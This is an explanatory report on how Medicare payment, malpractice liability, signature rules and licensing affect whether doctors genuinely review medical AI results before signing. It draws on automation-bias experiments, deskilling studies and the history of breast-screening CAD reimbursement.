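# How Payment and Liability Rules Shape Human Review of Medical AI

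## What a doctor's signature on an AI result certifies, and how review can be measured

Medical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as marking suspected bleeding on a head scan, grading a photograph of the retina, drafting a report or recommending a drug. In the United States, a licensed person, usually a doctor, must approve the results of most such systems before they are issued. This approval, usually a signature, is called the sign-off, and the person who gives it and answers for it is the signer. The sign-off protects patients only if it follows genuine review, meaning that the signer examines the underlying evidence and would often catch an AI error. A doctor can also sign without examining the evidence, and the finished report may read exactly the same. Whether a patient gets genuine review depends partly on how the signer earns money, who pays when an error does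 harm, what the signer legally certifies by signing and the requirements of medical licensing.

### One head scan, from software to paid claim

For example, a 70-year-old woman has bad headaches. She has Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and her doctor sends her to an independent imaging centre for a CT scan of the head. A technologist runs the scanner, and software marks a bright patch on the images as possible bleeding. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, opens the scan in an office across town, decides whether the patch is blood, and writes and signs a report. Her own doctor receives the report and acts on it, and Medicare receives two bills.

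Both bills use CPT code 70450, for a head CT without contrast dye. CPT codes are billing codes for medical services, maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA). The centre bills the technical component, which covers equipment, staff and supplies. The radiologist bills the professional component, which covers the interpretation and written report. Medicare's 2026 rate for the whole service is $106.55, according to the *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series*, a list of imaging fees. The professional component is $39.41 of that, which leaves $67.14 for the centre. If she had been a hospital patient, the hospital would have collected the technical component through its own payment systems, under the rules in the *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2025), the billing handbook of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The software's developer does not bill Medicare in this example.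 The centre or the radiology practice buys the software, and the payment for code 70450 is the same whether or not software was used on the scan.

Suppose the patch was blood and the report calls the scan normal. The patient can sue the radiologist for the reading, and usually the radiologist's employer too. She can sue the centre if it ran the scanner badly or installed the software carelessly, and the developer if the software was defective. If the report had been right and nobody had acted on it, she could sue her own doctor. The radiologist is the easiest of these to identify because the report carries the radiologist's name.

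A malpractice claim has four elements, and the patient must prove all of them:

- Duty: the doctor owed this patient care. Agreeing to read her scan normally settles that.
- Breach: the reading fell below the standard of care, the conduct that a court expects of a reasonably competent professional. Expert witnesses usually tell the court what that conduct is.
- Causation: a proper reading would have changed what happened to her.
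- Damages: she suffered a real injury or loss.

If a radiologist signs an AI result without opening the scan and the software is right, nobody is injured and there are no grounds for a malpractice suit. Signing without review can lead to a malpractice claim only when the result is wrong, the error harms the patient and the patient finds out.

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning, often without proving carelessness. Such a claim is less certain to succeed against a maker of diagnostic software, because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product and the maker can argue that it owed its warnings to the doctor, who then made the decision.

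### How Medicare prices the reading

Medicare calculates the $39.41 with a formula. It gives each service relative value units (RVUs) for the doctor's work, practice expense and malpractice expense, adjusts them for local costs, and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor, as CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) explains. For most doctors that factor is $33.40 in 2026, so the head CT reading is worth about 1.18 units. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the factor falls to $32.63 in 2027. Most of that 2.31% cut comes from the expiry of a one-year increase that Congress had passed for 2026, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026). If the units for a head CT don't change, Medicare will pay about $38.50 for the same reading in 2027.

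The work relative value unit (RVU) measures the time and effort a service typically takes a doctor, and many employers also count work RVUs to set a doctor's pay. The number of work RVUs doesn't change with the individual case. A radiologist who studies a scan for ten minutes earns the same fee as one who glances at the same scan for forty seconds, and the quicker one has over nine minutes left for other scans.

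Medicare rarely pays just for checking, either. In an emergency room, the treating doctor often reads an X-ray first and a radiologist reads it again later. Medicare generally pays for only one interpretation. If it has already paid the treating doctor, it treats the radiologist's reading as quality control, a service to the hospital, and denies the claim. In one example in CMS's manual, however, Medicare pays both doctors when the radiologist agrees that the patient has no pneumonia but also spots a possible tumour. A second reading can therefore earn a fee when it finds something new, but it generally earns nothing extra when it only confirms the first, as most careful checks of a good AI system would.

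### What the signature asserts

At minimum, a signature identifies who is responsible for an entry. CGS's *SIGNATURES* (2013), guidance from a contractor that handles Medicare claims, quotes the federal requirement of "a legible identifier", handwritten or electronic. A stamp does not count, and Medicare denies claims for services whose records lack a proper signature, but these rules do not address how carefully the signer reviewed the entry.

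The payment rules ask for more. To earn the professional component, a doctor must produce an "interpretation and report" that covers the findings, the relevant clinical issues and, where available, earlier results for comparison. CMS contrasts this with a mere "review", and its example of a review is a note reading "fx-tibia", for a broken shinbone. Medicare pays nothing separate for that. (The vocabulary is awkward, since a "review" in this sense is less than genuine review.)

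Electrocardiogram (EKG) machines print their own interpretation of the heart tracing, so doctors faced a version of the AI question long ago. A reader of a billing newsletter asked whether doctors could write that they agreed with the printout and sign. Pediatric Coding Alert's *John Hancock Alone Might Not Cut It for EKGs* replied that CPT requires a separate written report, and that a payer that follows CPT strictly will probably deny a claim that shows only agreement and a signature. Requiring a report was a rough test of effort when the doctor had to compose it, but it is a much weaker test once software can draft one.

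The closest thing to a rule about signing someone else's reading concerns residents, who are doctors in training. Under CMS's *Teaching Physician Services* (2011), when a resident prepares and signs an interpretation, the supervising doctor must state that he or she personally reviewed both the image and the resident's reading, and must either agree with the reading or edit it. This requirement comes close to defining genuine review, and Medicare does not pay if the supervisor only countersigns.

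Medicare's rule for residents' reports has two weaknesses as a model for AI. First, it requires the supervisor's statement only when a resident has also signed the report. When the supervisor's signature is the only one, Medicare assumes that the supervisor did the interpretation personally. Software doesn't sign reports, so on a literal reading Medicare would make the same assumption about a report that software drafted. The rule predates such software and does not mention it. Second, the required statement is only one sentence long. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations* gives its doctors a sample for a CT scan, in which the supervisor has "personally reviewed" the scan and the resident's interpretation and agrees with the findings. The statement makes a false claim of review easier to punish, but it is poor evidence that anyone looked at the scan, because a reporting system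 can insert it automatically.

Whether a signature is necessary at all depends on what kind of work the software does. In 2021 the AMA's CPT panel accepted a scheme with three classes of AI service, which the AMA revised in 2026. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* originally defined them by what the machine does for the doctor:

- Assistive: it "detects clinically relevant data without analysis or generated conclusions".
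- Augmentative: it "analyzes and/or quantifies data to yield clinically meaningful output".
- Autonomous: it "automatically interprets data and independently generates clinically meaningful conclusions", with no doctor involved at the time.

The first two classes require a doctor's interpretation and report, and the third does not. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, in the 2025 edition of the code book, gives an example of each: a risk assessment from an EKG, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries from images, and automated retinal imaging. Autonomous services have three levels. At the first, the AI offers a diagnosis or a plan, and a doctor must act to carry it out. At the second, the AI starts the process and alerts a doctor, who can override it. At the third, the AI starts treatment or other management, and a doctor who disagrees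 must act to contest it. The software that marked the patch on the head scan fits the assistive class best, so the radiologist's $39.41 pays for a full reading of the scan rather than a quick check of the software's mark.

The last layer is state licensing law, which reserves diagnosis and treatment for licence holders. A radiologist who reads images remotely generally needs a licence in the patient's state. Licence holders may use tools but are still responsible for the result. A 2025 Texas law allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis if the practitioner stays within the scope of the licence, no other law restricts the use, and the practitioner reviews all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, guidance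 from a malpractice insurer, lists financial penalties and, for repeat offenders, suspension or loss of the licence. Unlike malpractice law, such a rule can apply to a doctor who did not examine the AI's results even if they all happened to be right. But a board would need a way to tell that the doctor had not examined them, and a record-keeping standard does not obviously provide one.

### Measuring whether the signer looked

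The simplest measure of review is whether the signer opened the source image. Viewing software usually logs this, and such logs helped send one radiologist to prison. The Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes the case of Rajashahker Reddy, whose company read scans remotely for hospitals in the Southeast. Over eight months in 2007 and 2008, he signed more than 70,000 reports, close to 290 a day. Computer records showed he had viewed the images fewer than 5,900 times. Assistants with no medical qualification had looked at most of the scans and prepared the reports. In some cases they also signed for him with his password, including while he was on planes without internet access. He received a sentence of four and a half years and had to repay $919,000.

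The assistants did roughly the job that drafting software does now. The case shows that access logs can reveal when a doctor has signed reports without opening the images. But logs are good evidence only if the signer cannot edit them, and Reddy told employees to destroy the logs and fabricate new ones when investigators asked for them. The logs also would not have exposed a radiologist who opened every image for two seconds.

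Measuring review time catches that radiologist. It works best as a minimum, since nobody can read the many slices of a head CT in two seconds. Above that minimum, review time is less informative, because an experienced reader may read a normal scan quickly and well, and a scan can sit open while its reader takes a phone call.

Review is better measured by two override rates, which are how often the signer overrides the AI when it is wrong and how often when it is right. Hospitals and vendors can more easily count how often the signer and the AI agree, but they can't judge the review from that number alone. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 scans, 20 of which the AI gets wrong.

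| Signer | Overrides when AI is wrong (of 20) | Overrides when AI is right (of 980) | Agreement with AI | Wrong reports sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 20 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Careful but fallible reader | 10 | 0 | 99% | 10 |
| Signs everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Overrides only correct results | 0 | 10 | 99% | 30 |

Two of these signers agree with the AI 99% of the time, but one of them sends out three times as many wrong reports as the other. The perfect reader has the lowest agreement of the four. When the AI is accurate, agreement will be high whatever the signer does.

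The override rates are harder to get because someone has to know which AI results were wrong. In ordinary practice, that becomes clear only later, through surgery, another scan or a second expert, if it ever does. Errors are also scarce, which makes the estimates imprecise. If a signer catches 10 of 20 errors, the measured catch rate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. To get more data, a hospital can use as many planted cases as it needs. These are test cases with known answers, mixed into ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches them. A hospital can also have the signer record an independent first reading before seeing the AI result, which shows what the signer would have found alone.

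### When careful review pays the signer

A simple model helps to show how pay and liability pull on the decision to look. It is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Careful review pays the signer when

p × c × L > w × t

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, c the chance that a careful look catches the error, L the signer's expected cost from an uncaught error, w the value of a minute to the signer and t the minutes that a careful look takes.

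Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a careful look catches half the errors, and an uncaught error costs the signer $1,000 on average. Review then saves the signer an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10 per case. If a minute of the signer's time is worth $5 and the look takes two minutes, review also costs $10, so the signer has no financial reason to prefer reviewing or skipping it. If the AI improves and is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the expected saving drops to $2.50 and review no longer pays. It would pay again only if the look took less than half a minute or the average cost of an uncaught error rose above $4,000.

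L is the signer's own expected cost, after allowing for errors that do no harm, patients who never sue and the share that insurance pays, which is why it may look low for a missed brain bleed. The patient stands to lose far more. If an uncaught error does $50,000 of harm on average, a careful look at the better AI's result costs the signer $10 and is worth $2.50 to the signer and $125 to the patient.

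A more accurate AI can leave patients worse off if the signer stops checking its results. If the AI's error rate is just above 2% and the signer reviews carefully, catching about half the errors, about ten errors per thousand cases get through. If the error rate falls to 1.5% and the signer stops reviewing, fifteen get through. Without review, the error rate has to fall below about 1% before patients are better off than they were at the start. At 0.5%, five errors per thousand cases get through.

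Pay per case affects the model through w, the value of a minute of the radiologist's time. At $39.41 a reading, a w of $5 corresponds to about eight minutes per scan. If software lets the radiologist finish a scan in four minutes, w rises to about $10, and the same two-minute look costs $20 in lost income instead of $10. For a radiologist on a flat salary with no volume target, w is close to zero in money terms, and the model predicts careful review even with a very accurate AI.

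The model leaves out conscience, reputation and pride in the work, which are a large part of why doctors check things that nobody pays them to check. Plenty of radiologists would open every image at any value of p. The model does show the direction of the financial incentive, which matters more as the caseload grows and the AI's errors become rarer. It also treats c as fixed, although a signer who is trying hard may still miss an error because the software has already given an answer. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and its size has to be measured by experiment.

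## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers can estimate c, the chance that a careful look catches an AI error, by giving clinicians AI results that the researchers know are wrong and counting how many the clinicians correct. In such experiments, clinicians have both accepted wrong advice that they had the means to reject and rejected correct advice that would have fixed their own mistakes.

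### Accepting wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this type and published it in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image came a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

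| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. They don't show how readers did without a suggestion, so part of each gap comes from right suggestions helping readers. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. That is slightly worse than the invented example in the previous section, which assumed that a careful look catches half of the AI's errors.

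Dratsch's fake product gave only a category, but many doctors now consult language models, which also produce fluent arguments for their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of such advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

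About 70% of the doctors looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Doctors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with clean advice and 73.3% with corrupted advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over all six cases, but the corrupted advice contained errors in only three. If it did no harm on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. Whether it helped is unknown, because every doctor in the trial had taken it.

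Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a model that cites its sources. They recruited 46 doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, and gave each of them 16 questions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their first answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

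In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started out right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of those 48. Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA's answer kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. The gap is too large to be noise, even with so few decisions, but it doesn't prove that the citations caused it. The doctors judged the citations themselves, and a doctor whom CORA had already partly persuaded may have been more likely to see a citation as supporting its answer.

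Two pathology studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). Correct advice fixed a wrong first judgement in only 29, so the advice caused more errors than it corrected. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which adopting a wrong AI result made a pathologist's assessment worse in only 12 observations (0.2%).

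Part of the difference arises because both percentages are shares of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Chanda's doctors gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 17 decisions, which is 2.3% of all their decisions but 35% of those in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong. A vendor could truthfully quote the 2.3% and a critic the 35%, but the 35% is the relevant figure for judging a signer.

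Experience seems to help clinicians catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of residents who had finished a breast imaging rotation held steady. But these studies are small, and the experienced readers in Dratsch's study were still wrong more often than not.

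### Rejecting right advice

The doctors in Chanda's study made the opposite mistake at almost the same rate. They did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 (36%) of the 171 decisions where their own first answer was wrong and CORA's was right.

The same thing seems to happen in general diagnosis. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, a 2025 trial on managing patients, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but they did not clearly beat the model alone. Doctors who kept all of the model's good advice and fixed some of the bad would have beaten it.

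Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether professional radiologists reading chest X-rays saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The histories improved performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. When combining the evidence, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own impression.

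Invented numbers help show the second mistake. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that, taken alone, triples the odds. The AI has used the shadow and much else in the same image, and its evidence overall divides the odds by nine.

- The AI's result already includes the shadow, so the right odds are 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, a probability of about 1.2%.
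- A radiologist who treats the shadow as separate evidence counts it again and gets 3 × 1/81 = 1/27, or about 3.6%.
- If the radiologist also underweights the AI, so that it divides the odds by three instead of nine, the result is 3 × 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/9. That is 10%, exactly where the patient started.

If the AI's evidence had multiplied the odds by nine instead, the two mistakes would have cancelled out and the radiologist would have reached the right answer, 50%. So in this example the mistakes cause harm when the radiologist and the AI disagree, and those disagreements are the reason for having a reviewer.

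Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best arrangement is to give each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human assisted by AI. This fits poorly with most medical rules, because a sign-off requirement usually results in a human assisted by AI. However, experiments of this type observe readers over a few dozen cases, and radiologists who use a product for years may get better at weighing its output.

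The effect of AI also varies widely between radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who assessed 324 chest X-ray cases for 15 findings. Each radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each finding, and error was the distance between that probability and the truth. Across all findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists' average error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For judging whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of that spread is luck, but after correcting for it, the half of the group who did better with AI still improved by about 0.5 points and the other half got worse by about 0.4.

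Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Unaided skill did not predict it either. They measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another, because a radiologist who has bad luck on some cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases with it. Using the same cases for both measurements would therefore have made it look as if AI helps weak readers most.

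Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was mostly accurate, whereas the small studies in which seniority protected readers measured resistance to wrong advice. A senior reader who mostly ignores the AI avoids its errors but also misses its help, and the two effects could roughly cancel. This is a guess, but it is consistent with both results. A department can't assume that its senior radiologists are the safe choice to sign off on AI-assisted readings. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist's response to the AI directly.

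Discounting the AI also gives radiologists little protection against its worst errors, because even those who give it too little weight still give it some, and a large enough error can skew their judgment. Predictions within 20 points of the truth reduced the radiologist's error by 0.7 points on average, while those more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points.

### What people are accountable for

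Malpractice law, licensing and signature requirements rest on the assumption that people check more carefully when they must answer for the result. Psychologists tested this assumption in simulated flight tasks long before medical AI was common.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes the basic set-up. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges never were. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Psychologists call the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed recommendations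 commission errors. In radiology, an omission error would be missing a bleed that the software did not mark, and a commission error would be reporting a nonexistent bleed because the software marked one.

Overconfidence in the aid does not explain these errors. It was right 94% of the time, and the students guessed about 82%. A doctor who tells a survey that AI is unreliable may therefore still sign whatever it produces. (The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100 against 84, which is why people install such aids.)

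In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held students accountable for different aspects of a task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, but accountability for other aspects did not have that effect. This suggests that the effect of holding radiologists accountable depends on what they are accountable for. A hospital that questions its radiologists about turnaround times and work RVUs every month, but about missed findings only after a lawsuit, is holding them accountable mainly for speed.

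Other results are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless they were held accountable. In *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested trained pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. One possible explanation is that professionals already feel accountable, so an experimenter can't add much. If so, the threat of a lawsuit may have little effect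 on careful doctors and mostly affect the others.

Telling people they are responsible can also be too vague to change what they do. In *Check the box!*, people chose among job applicants with the help of an AI system's dashboard. One group read that the system makes errors, another read that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group got only general information. In the first task, the group warned about errors clicked an average of 22 times in one of the detailed views, compared with 14.5 for the group told they were responsible and 12 for the control group. Across the experiment, only the warning about errors led to more checking, and people who checked more chose better applicants. A signature line resembles the notice about responsibility. Going by this experiment, a hospital would do better to show signers the AI's recent mistakes, although choosing job applicants is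 quite different from reading head scans.

Nobody has shown how long such effects last. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviewed the literature and noted that the experiments were mostly short and that the researcher was in the room as an authority figure. Wilkins ran an experiment without an authority figure, told half of the 40 participants to expect an interview afterwards, and found some differences in how they played a game with an automated partner. The game did not test whether people catch a machine's errors. A doctor who signs a wrong report may not be sued for years, if at all. Participants in these accountability experiments faced, at most, an awkward conversation, so we can't infer from these experiments how large L, the signer's expected cost from an uncaught error, has to be before a signer checks more carefully.

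### Reading first, recording a judgement and seeing reasons

If the AI's answer influences what the signer sees, the obvious remedy is for the signer to read the case independently first. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which Everett and colleagues used AI as a first opinion for some doctors and as a second opinion for others. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These results are averages, which combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad, so they don't show which order catches more of the AI's errors.

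Reading a case before seeing the AI's answer doesn't make doctors immune to its errors. Chanda's dermatologists wrote down their own answers before they saw CORA's, but when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also began with their own estimate. Neither comparison included doctors who saw the AI's answer first, who might well have done worse.

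Another remedy is to make the signer record a judgement about the evidence, and Chanda and colleagues used a fairly strict version. The doctors had to mark whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and an instruction above every item reminded them to judge this separately from whether the answer was correct. In 15 of the 23 decisions in which they marked a citation as supporting a wrong answer, they then abandoned their own correct answer. A form can only record the signer's judgement, and here that judgement was wrong. The study had no group without the rating task, so the task may still have prevented other errors.

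Explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch AI errors. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found in a randomised study that systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which suggests judging explanations by whether they make verification easier. An arrow pointing at the suspicious part of a scan may help because it makes the check quicker, while a paragraph of fluent reasoning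 gives the clinician signing off more to read and more reasons to agree.

Confidence scores have a similar limit. The AI in the study by Yu and colleagues gave all its advice as probabilities, so readers always saw how confident it was, but this didn't protect them from the largest errors. A prediction that is 80 points off is a confident mistake, and a confidence score can alert the signer only to uncertain predictions.

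### Whether doctors lose skill after using AI

All of these remedies rely on the signer being able to find the error without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, raised the possibility that this ability fades. They studied experienced doctors at Polish centres that had introduced software to mark polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors working without the software found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

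The study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the patients or the workload, could account for some of the fall. However, Troya and colleagues had found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on, which is a plausible mechanism for the fall.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the AI software, while they had it and after it was removed. They counted how often the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

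| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from beginning to end. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, about what chance would produce.

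Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. A doctor who alternates may look less hard on the days without it and recover once it is gone. If that is right, the Polish study is more relevant to medical sign-off, since signers will go on using AI every day. The Norwegian result is also too uncertain to be very reassuring. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after the software, relative to before, runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

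### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most readers in these experiments had no patient who could be hurt, no queue of other scans and nobody who might sue. Doctors in practice are probably more careful in some respects, but several of the differences tend to make them less careful.

One difference between these experiments and ordinary practice is how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, and in the Pakistan experiment the advice was corrupted in three of six. A doctor who meets an error every second or third case may well become suspicious. With an AI that errs once in a hundred cases, a doctor may go days without seeing a mistake, and so has less to reinforce the habit of checking. Disease is also far more common in test sets than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz,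 Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a test set with one cancer for every healthy woman, whereas in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

Laboratory experiments can imitate only the time pressure of a clinician's queue. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not change the rate of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The session was short and timed, and no participant's income depended on the number of cases. Fear of a lawsuit is harder to imitate. It could make doctors more or less willing to overrule the AI, since they may worry more about having overruled a correct AI than about having followed a wrong one.

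Records from practice avoid these problems, but they rarely show which AI results were wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system through more than 100,000 scans as the hospital system introduced AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others almost none. Meanwhile, the number of scans per radiologist per month nearly doubled, reading speed stayed about the same and patient mortality did not change.

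The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned, correctly, that the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking. Steady mortality is somewhat reassuring, but it is a coarse measure because most missed small clots aren't fatal. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a result with the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. In that randomised trial in working clinics, a classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes don't show whether the doctors weighed its advice or ignored it, or what they would have done with a wrong assessment. Testing that would require planted cases in which the chatbot's assessment is deliberately wrong.

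## Breast screening: paying for a second reading by software or by a person

Breast screening is one of the few areas of medicine where records from ordinary practice show which readings were wrong. If a radiologist calls a mammogram normal and the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer a few months later, the diagnosis usually reaches a cancer registry, and researchers can match it to the reading. Health systems have tried two ways of getting a second look at each mammogram. In the United States, Medicare paid extra for software that marks suspicious spots, while many European programmes have a second radiologist read the images.

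### Medicare's extra payment for software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on a mammogram that look like a lump or a cluster of calcium specks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, approved it for mammography in 1998. Radiologists were meant to examine the mammogram and form an opinion before switching on the marks and rechecking each marked place. They were not meant to drop a suspicion because the software hadn't marked it. Used this way, CAD can lead radiologists to find more cancers and raise more false alarms, but it can't make them miss a cancer they would have found alone.

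CAD spread slowly at first, and in 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare started paying for it in 2002. CMS's *Medicare Hospital Manual* (2002) gives the new billing code, 76085, which covers the computer analysis and "further physician review for interpretation". A centre could bill this add-on code only with a screening mammogram, and Medicare's system returned CAD claims without the mammogram code. It rejected both codes if the woman was too young or had been screened too recently. None of these checks covered whether the radiologist had read the mammogram before seeing the software's marks, or had looked at the marks at all.

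Most of Medicare's add-on payment was for running the software. From March 2003 the add-on was worth $19.13, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), a report on a radiology news site. The technical component, for the software, was $15.82, and the professional component, for the radiologist, was $3.31. (AuntMinnie gives the 2002 total as $17.14, but the two components and the reported 7.8% rise both indicate $17.74.) For comparison, Medicare's limit for an entire screening mammogram in 2000 was $67.81, including $21.69 for the interpretation.

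A centre that ran CAD on 5,000 Medicare patients a year would have collected about $79,000 for the technical component. If the radiologist's time was worth $5 a minute, the $3.31 professional component paid for about 40 seconds of looking at the CAD marks. The radiologist earned the same $3.31 even if they spent those 40 seconds on the next patient's mammogram.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms by 2008. The cost eventually exceeded $400 million a year. The timing suggests that payment drove much of the growth, since CAD use had grown little in the three years when it had FDA approval but no payment. But clinics were also switching from film to digital mammography in these years, which meant they no longer had to scan each film for the software.

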